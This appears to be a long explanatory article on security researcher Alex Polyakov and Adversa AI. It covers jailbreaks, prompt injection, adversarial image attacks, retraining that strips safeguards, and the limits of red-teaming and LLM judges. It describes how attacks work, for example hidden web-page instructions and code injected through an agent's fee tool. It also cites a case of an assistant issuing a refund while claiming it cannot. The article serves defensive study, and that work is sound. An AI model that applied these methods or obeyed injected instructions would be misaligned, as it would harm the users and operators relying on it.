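# Alex Polyakov on AI red teaming, robustness and regulation

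## Who Alex Polyakov is and where his view began

Alex Polyakov is a computer security researcher and a co-founder of Adversa AI, an Israeli company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and sells testing and protection to the businesses that run them. He holds that an attacker can break any AI model with enough effort, and most of his views on testing and regulation follow from that. He appears in older articles as Adversa's chief executive, but the company now lists him on its site as chief technology officer, with Daniel Rubinstein as chief executive. It credits him with twenty years in offensive security, which means breaking into computer systems so that their owners can fix them. He also holds posts in several groups that write security guidance for AI.

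### From business software to AI

Polyakov started out as a penetration tester. Companies paid him to break into their systems and report how he had done it. In an undated interview, vpnMentor's *ERPScan*, he said he had done this work for about five years and recalled how much he had enjoyed feeling, as a young man, that he could get into any system he tried. On one job he came across SAP, the software that many large companies use for accounts, purchasing and payroll, and he broke into it in under fifteen minutes. After two years of SAP assessments, he decided there were too many flaws to look for by hand. ERPScan, the company he founded, sold software that looked for them automatically.

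He also said that new customers usually first encountered ERPScan through a testing job, and that the results often helped them justify the cost of the automated tools. He makes much the same argument about AI, that an expert gets in quickly but there are more holes than experts can find, so software has to do the searching. He had arrived at this argument with another kind of system, before he had an AI product to sell.

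Polyakov's company biography overstates his role in the history of server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack in which an outsider gets a trusted server to send requests on the outsider's behalf, so that they pass the firewall as friendly traffic. Adversa credits him with co-inventing SSRF, but the abstract of his own Black Hat talk, *SSRF vs. Business Critical Applications* (2012), dates discussion of the idea to 2008. Dark Reading's *Hiding SAP Attacks In Plain Sight* (2012) gives the same date and credits him with being the first to show how the attack could work against business software like SAP, which is real research but a smaller contribution than inventing SSRF.

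In June 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned ERPScan because, according to *Treasury Sanctions Russian Federal Security Service Enablers* (2018), it belonged to Digital Security, a Russian company that the Treasury accused of helping Russia's security service. The Treasury did not sanction Polyakov himself. He replied, according to Computing's *ERPScan named in new US sanctions* (2018), that ERPScan had been a private Dutch company since 2014 and was not a subsidiary of any other company. He acknowledged that the two firms shared a shareholder and that he had worked at Digital Security after university.

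Adversa came next. In a 2023 interview, which Adversa AI (2023) summarised on its site, Polyakov said the company was launched because people were relying more on AI and AI systems had weaknesses. He added that it had been a research lab before it sold anything. Its exact start date is unclear. The startup directory Startupim gives November 2021, but Adversa had published the study that first brought it press attention by April of that year.

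### The basic terms

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a developer might set up a homework chatbot to give hints but never the finished answer. A pupil jailbreaks it if they get the answers by asking for a short play in which a wizard reads out the answer sheet.

In a *prompt injection*, instructions are hidden in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Suppose someone adds a line of white text to a web page about volcanoes, telling any AI that reads the page to finish with a joke about cheese. The pupil asks for a summary of the page and gets the joke as well. This resembles SSRF because in both cases an outsider acts through a system that others trust.

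A *guardrail* is a filter or rule around a model that blocks unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. The tutor's maker could add a small program that compares every reply with the answer sheet and blocks any that match. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. It is a matter of degree, so a tutor that first reveals an answer on the fiftieth wizard prompt is more robust than one that does so on the second. *AI red teaming* is attacking an AI system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The maker might pay ten teenagers to spend a weekend trying to get answers out of the tutor and writing down what worked.

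The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks that is the closest thing to an official reference. According to the OECD's summary, the part on generative AI covers direct and indirect prompt injection (the volcano page is an example of the indirect kind). The part on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, covers three older types of attack. Evasion fools a trained model with a doctored input, poisoning corrupts the training data, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Polyakov's view began with these older attacks.

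### Before the chatbots

In August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, Polyakov published *How to attack Machine Learning* on the website Towards Data Science. The article mostly surveys methods of attack, and one of them shows why he found the problem so hard to solve. In this attack, the attacker can see the inner workings of a program that assigns pictures to categories. For every pixel x_i and every category j, the attacker calculates how much the program's score F_j changes when that pixel changes, which is the partial derivative ∂F_j/∂x_i. These numbers form a table called the Jacobian matrix. The attacker then alters pixels one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the program's label changes, and a person looking at the altered picture may not notice any difference.

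Hiding a system's inner workings offers limited protection, because an outsider can send it many inputs, train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too, a property researchers call transferability.

Polyakov acknowledged that attacks that change many pixels by a tiny amount are easier to carry out but work poorly in real life, because a camera photographing a real object is likely to lose most of the changes. He concluded that there were no optimal solutions at the time and that "perhaps, we will not be able to invent a universal solution at all". He was surer about individual defences, and wrote that he could "say with certainty" that someone would get round a newly discovered way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. He found some comfort in AI's vulnerability, since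 people who know about it need not fear a war with AI.

A year later, the claim appeared without the 'perhaps'. Adversa AI's *'Protecting AI Solutions From Attacks' at ML Conference Online* (2020), the notice for a talk he gave in July 2020, states that nobody has found a silver bullet against these attacks and that nobody is likely to. The wording is the company's and may not be his. The notice also promised advice on getting the most protection at a reasonable cost, so it still treated defence as worthwhile.

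### The 2021 study

On 21 April 2021 Adversa AI published *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, which Polyakov wrote with Eugene Neelou, then the company's chief technology officer. The report surveys 1,932 papers from 2010 to 2019 on attacking or defending AI systems. The two men and their teams selected them from arXiv, the open archive where scientists post papers before peer review. They left out work on fairness, general reliability and controlling superintelligent AI unless it involved someone with malicious intent.

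They found 4 papers from 2010, 20 from 2015, 218 from 2017 and 1,002 from 2019, and a preliminary count for 2020 added over 1,500 more. The growth continued. Vassilev, presenting the NIST taxonomy, reported that an arXiv search returned more than 11,354 items from 2021 to July 2024, though a plain search isn't comparable to a hand-picked collection. About 65 percent of the attacked systems dealt with images and video and only 13 percent with language, a category that included speech recognition. Papers on attacks made up 49 percent of the total and papers on defences 47 percent, but Polyakov and Neelou judged that attacks were far ahead, with "dozens of effective attacks and almost no efficient defenses".

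These figures are about what researchers chose to study, and they are easily misreported. Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* (2021) reported that 65 percent of exploits involving AI target computer vision, but the study did not count real attacks. The same article gave 3,500 as the number of papers from the last two years. The study's yearly figures add up to about 2,500 for 2019 and 2020, and 3,500 is roughly the total for all eleven years. That second error came from Adversa's press release, which conflated the two totals.

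That release, *Adversa releases Secure and Trusted AI report* (2021), is also the source of the most widely repeated claim. In it the company stated that all of the 60 machine-learning models most commonly used in industry were "prone to at least one vulnerability". The study itself contains no such finding. Its method section explains how the team collected and sorted papers, but the study doesn't list the 60 models, explain how they were chosen or describe a test. The closest thing is a count of over 1,000 attack cases against more than 58 applications, where an application is a task such as face recognition or malware detection, not a particular model.

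The claim may well still be true, because it requires only one vulnerability per model. By 2021 researchers had published ways to fool most common kinds of image classifier, especially for an attacker with full access, and someone who tried those methods on sixty popular models would probably have found one that worked against each. So the claim is a fair warning to a company that assumed its off-the-shelf model was safe. But it doesn't show how much work each attack took, what access the attacker needed, whether the attack would have worked through a real camera or whether it would have caused any harm. And results from sixty models in 2021 can't show that every model is vulnerable, least of all later ones that developers have trained to resist attack.

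In the release, Polyakov himself warned that the industry was "alarmingly unready" for real attacks, and that public trust would decide whether societies adopt AI for good "or face another AI winter", a period in which money and interest drain out of the field, as happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. No winter followed. ChatGPT arrived nineteen months later, and people took to it very quickly even while users were swapping jailbreaks in public. His warning was conditional on a loss of trust, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that people will happily use a system they know to be breakable. He also proposed a remedy of more lasting interest, the early adoption of suitable standards and testing approaches, and gave as his example the work of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

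Some outlets largely repeated the release. Help Net Security's *AI industry alarmingly unprepared for real-world attacks* (2021) consists almost entirely of quotations and bullet points from it. Biometric Update was more careful. It saw no reason to doubt the findings, but it reminded readers that the study was part of the company's marketing and that sizable portions rested on "the expert opinions of our team", and it thought more hard statistics would have made a stronger case. The criticism is fair. The study's ranking of industries by risk depends on what the team calls expert matching, and the study includes a forecast that the market for AI security would reach two to six billion dollars by 2025. To their credit, Polyakov and Neelou also printed an outside expert's advice to avoid products that rely on "FUD marketing" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

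### The Hack In The Box talk

Five weeks later, on 27 May 2021, the two men presented the material to security specialists at Hack In The Box Amsterdam, which was held online that year because of the pandemic. In *The History of Adversarial AI*, Polyakov and Neelou (2021) placed it in a longer history in which each decade brings a new technology, then attacks on it, then defences. They assigned the 1990s to network security, the 2000s to endpoint security (protecting individual computers and other devices), the 2010s to application security and the 2020s to AI. The scheme is neat, and it suits a company that sells AI security. But work in the first three fields wasn't finished, and in their April study Polyakov and Neelou had conceded that ordinary application security "is not yet a solved problem".

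The slides for *The History of Adversarial AI* state the central claim, "AI applications were never inherently robust", beside a count of over 2,000 successful attacks on more than 100 applications. The word "inherently" leaves room for robustness that somebody adds later. The evidence is also skewed, because researchers who break a system write a paper about it and researchers who fail mostly don't. Published successes therefore show that many kinds of application can be broken, but not how often attacks fail.

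The talk did include one of Adversa's own tests. A maker of smart-home equipment wanted to know which facial recognition supplier was the most reliable. Adversa's team tried to fool the systems with physical objects, and glasses and bandanas worked best. The slides give no success rates and don't name the products, so readers can't check the result. They are more useful for understanding why the job was hard. The testers had to choose among attack goals, disguises, levels of knowledge about the system, algorithms, camera angles and even print qualities, and they called the combinations "countless". As with SAP, there was more to search than people could search by hand.

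Neelou and Polyakov offered companies a four-stage cycle, which they had adapted from established cybersecurity frameworks. In the *identify* stage, a company lists its AI models and data and works out who might attack them and how. *Protect* covers staff training, hardening the models and secure development. *Detect* covers monitoring, spotting attacks and red teaming, and *respond* covers investigating incidents and repairing the damage.

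Red teaming has a fairly modest place in this plan. In the fuller version in the April study, it is the last step of the third stage, and later steps rely on the results of earlier ones. It is there to measure robustness and check that the company's detection and response work. The study also calls for "regular" testing, which could mean once a year. Adversa AI had no automated red-teaming platform to sell at that point. In an entry for a business award, the company dates the launch of its platform to early 2023.

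On this basis, Polyakov argues that AI models stay breakable whatever their developers do, so testing must not stop. A model that passed last month may fail against an attack invented this month. He also argues that standards should call for testing, since many companies won't do it unless someone makes them. Neither conclusion follows automatically, because some breakable systems aren't worth attacking, and a test can be worth running without being worth imposing on everyone.

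## Why he says every model can be broken

Polyakov bases his argument on a comparison between AI, ordinary software and people. The fullest version is in *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, which Adversa AI posted on its site on 13 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post has no byline, but its author writes as "I" about going on a podcast with a Google security adviser. Wired attributed the post to "Polyakov and Adversa AI", according to the press quotes on Adversa AI's *Secure ML, AI, LLM* page. The argument is probably his, even if others at the company helped to write it up.

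### A third kind of target

Security specialists traditionally defend two kinds of target, software and people. Attackers exploit flaws in software with input that the programmers didn't expect. They exploit people through social engineering, such as persuading someone to give away a password. Adversa puts AI in a third category because it is open to both kinds of attack. A language model is a program, so attackers can tamper with the form of its input, and it also responds to ordinary language, so they can try to persuade it. They can also combine the two approaches.

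Adversa AI concedes that a chatbot does little harm by giving out information that people could find online. The company treats jailbreaks as a symptom of a general weakness to "logic manipulation", a term that also covers prompt injection and the doctored pictures Polyakov wrote about in 2019. How much the weakness matters depends on what a business lets the model decide. A customer can steal money by talking a model into approving refunds, while a pupil who talks an AI homework tutor into giving up an answer does little damage.

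As evidence, the company reported that the same method had got forbidden answers out of GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing. Bing had answered the first test question without any jailbreak, so the testers switched to a request that it did refuse. They didn't give success rates or say how many tries they had needed. They had the most trouble with Claude. Many methods that easily beat ChatGPT had failed on it, and its restrictions seemed to them to be part of the original design rather than a later addition. They expressed "big respect" for Anthropic's researchers. So even in 2023, by the company's own evidence, some models were much harder to break than others, and the developer's work made the difference.

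The comparison with people is the more useful half of the argument. Programmers can stop a particular attack by fixing the flaw in the code, but no amount of training makes an employee impossible to fool, because nobody can list every lie a stranger might tell. The developer of a model that accepts any text has the same problem, which is a good reason to expect new jailbreaks to keep turning up. It is a weaker reason to expect every model to fall to an attacker with realistic time and money. Banks employ people a good liar could fool, and they manage by limiting what one clerk can do and requiring a second signature on large payments.

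It is also unclear whether Polyakov thinks the weakness is permanent. He was a guest on Cloud Security Podcast by Google in March 2025, and the notes for the episode, *EP217 Red Teaming AI* (2025), include the host's question "much of this is unfixable, right?" but not Polyakov's answer. The 2023 post recommended better filtering and training models on examples of attacks, which suggests he thought these defenses could help at least somewhat.

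### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best models at a small fraction of the reported cost, and security researchers rushed to test it. Polyakov told Wired that R1 was another example of how "every model can be broken" and that breaking one was only a question of "how much effort you put in". Tangermann repeated the remark in the Futurism article *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, along with Polyakov's conclusion that companies must test continuously.

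In a comment reprinted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, he also said that every method Adversa tested on R1 had "worked flawlessly" and that many of the methods had been public for years. His claim that every model can be broken makes R1 an ordinary case, but this comment suggests that it was unusually weak, since DeepSeek hadn't dealt with attacks that anyone could look up.

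A larger test was in the news at the same time. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, and the University of Pennsylvania had run an automatic jailbreaking program against several models. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful ones, and measured the share for which the program found a jailbreak. They used software to spot refusals and people to check the results. The assessment cost less than $50. They published it on 31 January, and Dyos (2025) covered it for Fortune two days later in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

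The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1. Its success rate was 96 percent on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26 percent, or 13 requests, on OpenAI's o1-preview. SecurityWeek put the remaining models between 36 and 96 percent. R1 and Llama differ by only two requests, which could easily be luck. The difference between R1 and o1-preview is unlikely to be luck, because the margin of error for o1-preview runs from about 16 to 40 percent, far below R1's 100 percent.

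Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Llama's score counts against this, because Meta is one of the biggest spenders in the field and its model did almost as badly. Cisco also used the results to recommend that businesses buy third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells.

The test is good evidence for both parts of Polyakov's sentence, because the program broke every model to some extent and did so with few resources. But "broken" covers both a model that complied with every request and one that resisted three out of four, and someone choosing between them would want to know which was which.

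Breaking a model depends on the attacker's access as well as effort. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, found that anyone able to retrain R1 could remove its safeguards while keeping the quality of its answers. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), it reported the same weakness in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could retrain through the companies' own services. This supports Polyakov's view that R1 was not unusual, at least against attackers who can retrain a model.

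### How small chances add up

A simple calculation shows why effort matters so much. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that every try has the same probability p of succeeding and that the tries are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. All of n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

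1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attacker who makes 300 tries has about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once if p is 1 percent. If p is 0.01 percent, the chance is about 3 percent, and the attacker would need about 30,000 tries to raise it to 95 percent.

As n grows, the result approaches 1 unless p is exactly zero. In that sense, Polyakov is right that any model that sometimes fails can be broken. The same is true of combination locks, which people still buy. Buyers care about how long a lock takes to open and whether anyone will notice a stranger working on it.

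An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, because p rises as they go. One who keeps sending the same message does worse, because a model that refused it once will probably refuse it again, and the company may close the account. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco researchers Conley and Chang measured how much persistence helps against fifteen closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Depending on the model, success rates ran from about 2 to 65 percent with a single message and from about 8 to 88 percent when the attacker could continue the conversation. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who compares them on single messages may pick the wrong one.

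### What it takes to break newer models

A later DeepSeek model proved easy to break, which supports Polyakov's claim. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three kinds of attack that required little skill, and these succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area. The attacks took them roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without any changes.

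V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. When DeepSeek fixes its own service, it can't fix the copies people already have.

Findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are more mixed. Its researcher Xander Davies works on universal jailbreaks in the other sense, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described them as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a model saying something toxic once. By the end of 2025, his team had broken every leading model it had tested, but the time it needed had risen for some models from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The team also found open-weight models about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

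Seven hours is one working day for an expert, so a determined specialist could still get in, but it is a much bigger obstacle for someone with no experience who wants a quick answer. Safeguards are also stronger in some subjects than in others. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributed the improvement to engineering work, because a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. Developers who want more robust models apparently have to work on robustness directly.

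Anthropic has published some of that work. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trained them on examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the company's 2025 study, 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without the filters, and 4.4 percent against one with them. That February Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Several hundred people tried, and four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The filters failed, as Polyakov would have predicted, but only after participants had worked for thousands of hours in total.

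The first filters also added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a new version was far cheaper to run and refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting good ones.

FAR.AI provided an outside check in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran the same attacks against four leading models and calculated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all subjects, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6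 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's summary, that every leading model "has a price to break", is close to what Polyakov told Wired. But FAR.AI described poor security as a choice rather than a limit of the technology, because every weakness it found already had a known defence that some other developer was using. Its prices are rough and assume a low-effort attacker. On some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. A criminal gang could also afford $14,000. Still, the two strongest models cost more than two hundred times as much to break as the cheapest, and Polyakov allows for that difference only with the word "effort".

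### Adversa's ranking of 100 configurations

Adversa has published evidence of how much models differ in their resistance to attack. In April 2026 Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, described a new family of attacks that they had tested on ten OpenAI models. The following month Adversa AI published a ranking, with no named author, of how well 100 configurations from 17 vendors withstood these attacks. A configuration is a model with particular settings, so some models appear more than once. The testers made about 250 attempts on each configuration.

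Mistral Medium 3.1 did worst, failing on all 250 attempts, while 36 configurations never failed. The company concluded that the vulnerability is "neither universal nor random" and that businesses can now reduce their risk by choosing the right model. This is more careful than Polyakov's claim but doesn't contradict it, because it covers only one kind of attack.

The company then overstated its results by calling the 36 configurations "completely immune". By its own calculation, a configuration with no failures in 250 attempts could have a true failure rate as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 300 attempts would have about a 99 percent chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no failures in Adversa's ranking, but two months later FAR.AI broke it with other attacks for under $300. Adversa also wrote that Anthropic's Claude models were uniformly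 immune across 15 entries, but in its own table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 27 of 250 attempts in its default setting.

Its main explanation for the differences is reasoning. Attacks succeeded about 9 percent of the time against configurations that reasoned before answering and about 39 percent of the time against the rest. However, OpenAI and Anthropic made 32 of the 50 reasoning configurations and only 16 of the 50 others, so part of the gap may come from the developer rather than reasoning. GPT-5 resisted attacks much better with its normal reasoning than with the minimum, but GPT-5.1 resisted them less well. An earlier study, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), tried a wider range of attacks and found almost no difference on average, with success rates of 42.5 percent against reasoning models and 45.5 percent against others. The reasoning models did far better against some attacks and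 far worse against others.

### What mathematicians have proved

Tests can only show that nobody has broken a model yet. A proof could go further, and one from 2025 comes fairly close to Polyakov's position. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues studied external filters that check a language model's messages. They proved that for some models no efficient filter on incoming messages can work, because an attacker can easily write harmful messages that the filter can't tell apart from harmless ones. They also described a setting in which filtering the model's answers can't work either.

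The proof depends on two assumptions. The first, from cryptography, is that certain puzzles take a long time to solve. Mathematicians haven't proved this, but much of the internet's security depends on similar assumptions. The second is that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects, so the model can decipher messages that the filter can't. This is realistic, since a filter that checks every message has to be cheap to run.

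The result is narrower than "every model can be broken", because it shows only that such models exist. It also doesn't rule out a model that recognises harmful requests itself. Ball and colleagues argue that safety has to come from this ability, because a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence. The proof doesn't show what resources an attack on any product on sale would need. It is a strong argument against relying on a lightweight outside filter alone, as a business does if it buys a weak model and adds a guardrail.

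### Whether this is an arms race

Developers are winning against jailbreakers if they increase the effort an attack takes faster than jailbreakers can reduce it, even if no model ever becomes unbreakable. People often call this contest an arms race, which suggests that each side cancels out the other's gains, so that both spend more and neither gets safer. Davies takes a view of this kind when he describes attackers and defenders as evolving together.

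Defenders seem to have been winning lately on the best-protected models. The time British testers needed to break them rose from minutes to hours, and Anthropic's filters became cheaper to run. Attackers have gained from automation, as Cisco's $50 test shows, but FAR.AI's automated attacks failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend could still reverse, because a single discovery can bring down the cost of an attack overnight. Attackers hardly had to adapt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, since a jailbreak for the previous model still worked on it.

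Who benefits from the progress depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking help with a weapon can use whichever capable model is easiest to break, so one developer's improvements protect the public only if other developers catch up. A thief who wants a particular bank's AI assistant to approve a payment has to break that assistant, so the bank benefits from every extra hour this takes, even if other assistants are easier to break.

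## Continuous red teaming and the company that sells it

A bank that relies on an AI assistant needs to know how hard the assistant is to break, which can change from month to month. Polyakov recommends attacking it continuously. "If you're not continuously red-teaming your AI, you're already compromised," he told Wired, and Tangermann repeated the remark in Futurism.

Polyakov's company, Adversa AI, argues in a March 2026 post, *You have AI guardrails. Red teaming is how you know they're working*, that a test in November reveals little about a system in January. In between, businesses rewrite their prompts and connect new tools, suppliers replace the model underneath, and attackers publish new methods every month. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general technical guide, also recommends continuous red teaming, because a system that passes before launch may fail after a model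 upgrade. DeepSeek could have rerun old jailbreaks before releasing V4-Pro and caught the one that Struppek and colleagues used on it.

Experiments with adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure, point to a different weakness in one-off tests. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports two automated attacks of this kind on an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Without protection, one attack succeeded 98 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, lowered those figures only to 97.9 and 39.9 percent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes defences that let through few of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark but up to half of the adaptive ones. A company that ran the fixed attacks every night would still have missed these weaknesses,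 because finding them required a better attacker.

Polyakov's line works better as advice to assume that an untested system has vulnerabilities than as a literal claim. That is a safe assumption, given how many models researchers have broken. The literal claim is false because a system is compromised only once an attacker has got into it, and an untested system may never have attracted one. Regular testing also doesn't keep attackers out by itself.

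*Red teaming agentic AI*, Adversa AI's own guidance from April 2026, is milder. It compares three ways to organise the work. An outside firm can test a few scenarios in depth, but its report starts to go out of date immediately. An in-house team knows the product well, but specialists are hard to hire and harder to keep. A continuous platform covers more ground and can rerun its tests, but "automation does not replace expert judgment", and its findings pile up if nobody is responsible for fixing them. The company expects most large businesses to combine all three. It accepts that periodic tests may be enough for a system that rarely changes, so a firm with one simple chatbot could follow this advice without buying the platform.

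### How the testing cycle works

Suppose a shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can refund orders of up to $50. The testers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. One likely attacker is a customer who wants free money and can only type into the chat window. Another is a supplier who can hide instructions in a product description that the assistant will read.

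Next, software writes the attacks. *CART* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with three roles. A challenger, usually another language model, writes an attack, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The challenger adapts to the results during the test. If the assistant refuses a blunt demand for money but is less firm when a customer mentions a broken kettle, the next attempts build on that story.

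The judge has to check both what the assistant wrote and what it did, because the assistant could apologise for being unable to help and issue the refund anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore recommends recording every step an agent takes. It also recommends that human experts look for attacks that software misses, especially those that take several steps. The shop then fixes what the testers found, for instance by enforcing the $50 limit in the payment system instead of in the assistant's instructions. The testers save each successful attack and rerun it against every new version before release.

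Adversa sold a platform that automated most of this. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Break your AI before attackers do* described how a new model version or a changed prompt triggered a scan, the platform wrote attacks tailored to the business, and a second scan checked the fixes. In the company's example, basic attacks failed against a financial firm's assistant that had two guardrails. The platform then inferred that the assistant used a tool to calculate fees, injected code through it, and took full control. Adversa doesn't name the customer, so outsiders can't check the story, but it does show why an attacker who understands the business finds more than one who works through a list of known jailbreaks.

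### Where the cycle goes wrong

Testers usually have a language model score the replies, because nobody can read tens of thousands of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human verdicts on 6,442 samples and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Standard judges substantially overcounted successful attacks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the damage. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the test will then report a success rate of

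TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 1 percent of attacks on the shop's assistant succeed, and the judge flags 90 percent of successes but also wrongly flags 5 percent of failures. The test will show a success rate of about 5.9 percent. If the shop then fixes every hole, the next test will still show 5 percent, so the shop will struggle to tell whether the repair worked.

Missing a successful attack is the more dangerous error. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), testing tools routinely record an attempt they can't score as a failed attack. This happens, for example, when a reply arrives cut off or the model's provider blocks it, and in those cases the attack was often working. The report then looks clean because it counts some of the best attacks as failures.

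Coverage is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on who is in the red team, what instructions they get and how many rounds they play. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examines harm that involves no attacker, in which the user means well but an agent misjudges a complicated situation and does damage. Adversa often warns customers that testing for prompt injection alone covers only a small part of the danger, but its estimate of that part varies. It is about 20 percent in the guardrails post, about 15 percent in Adversa AI's *Why chatbot red teaming won't save you from agentic AI disasters*, and 10 percent in the Adversa AI index's summary of another post. These percentages are guesses, because there is no agreed way to count every possible attack.

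Repairs can also be too narrow. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that training a model on known attacks leaves it brittle if the examples miss whole types of strategy. Adversa's platform offered an automatic patch for each attack, which is convenient but encourages this mistake. If the shop blocks stories about kettles, the next customer can claim to have a broken toaster, whereas a limit in the payment system stops both.

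### What a clean result proves

The formula for how small chances add up also works in reverse, under the same assumptions. Suppose that n attacks all fail. Statisticians look for the largest success rate p that would still produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time, so they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95 percent confidence, 300 clean attempts show only that the success rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 clean attempts, which is a good argument for automation because that is too many for a consultant to type by hand.

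The bound holds only if the test attacks resemble the real ones. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one attempt than to 300 separate ones. The bound also applies only to the version that was tested, so when the supplier changes the model, testers have to start counting again from zero. The need to start again is the best mathematical argument for Polyakov's advice.

Testing each request only once can be misleading too. Chouldechova's team sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without using a jailbreak. They sent each one 50 times, with the randomness of the replies turned up, and 83 percent of the requests produced at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for one attempt each, though with a different judge. But Chouldechova and colleagues also noticed that some of the requests, such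 as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful, so answering them doesn't make a model unsafe.

### Criticism of red teaming

The best-known criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), came early in the chatbot boom. It examined six exercises, five by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the problems, but they published so little that outsiders often couldn't tell. Internal teams also have reasons not to recommend blocking a launch, and external teams usually have no power to block one. Feffer and his colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. But the exercises had also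 found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed, and they called such tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient".

Later critics have mostly agreed that red teaming is useful but does less than people expect. Microsoft's team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on models and neglect the larger systems around them. Adversa agrees, since it urges customers to test an agent's tools and memory as well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears and rarely checking what the same person could have done with a search engine. That is a serious gap in testing whether a chatbot helps people build weapons, but it matters much less to the shop, which can measure the harm by counting refunds.

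A business can address the complaint about launches by deciding in advance not to release any version that fails its tests. No testing platform can guarantee that managers will keep to that decision when a launch is late.

### Rating 100 agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents on their exposure, the damage they could do and the strength of their defences. It found that 40 percent had wide exposure and weak defences, while only 11 percent had wide exposure and strong defences. Ninety-eight percent could read private data, take in material from outsiders and send information out. This combination is known as the *lethal trifecta* because a single hidden instruction can make such an agent leak private data. The report advises buyers to treat a clean security record as "unexamined, not safe".

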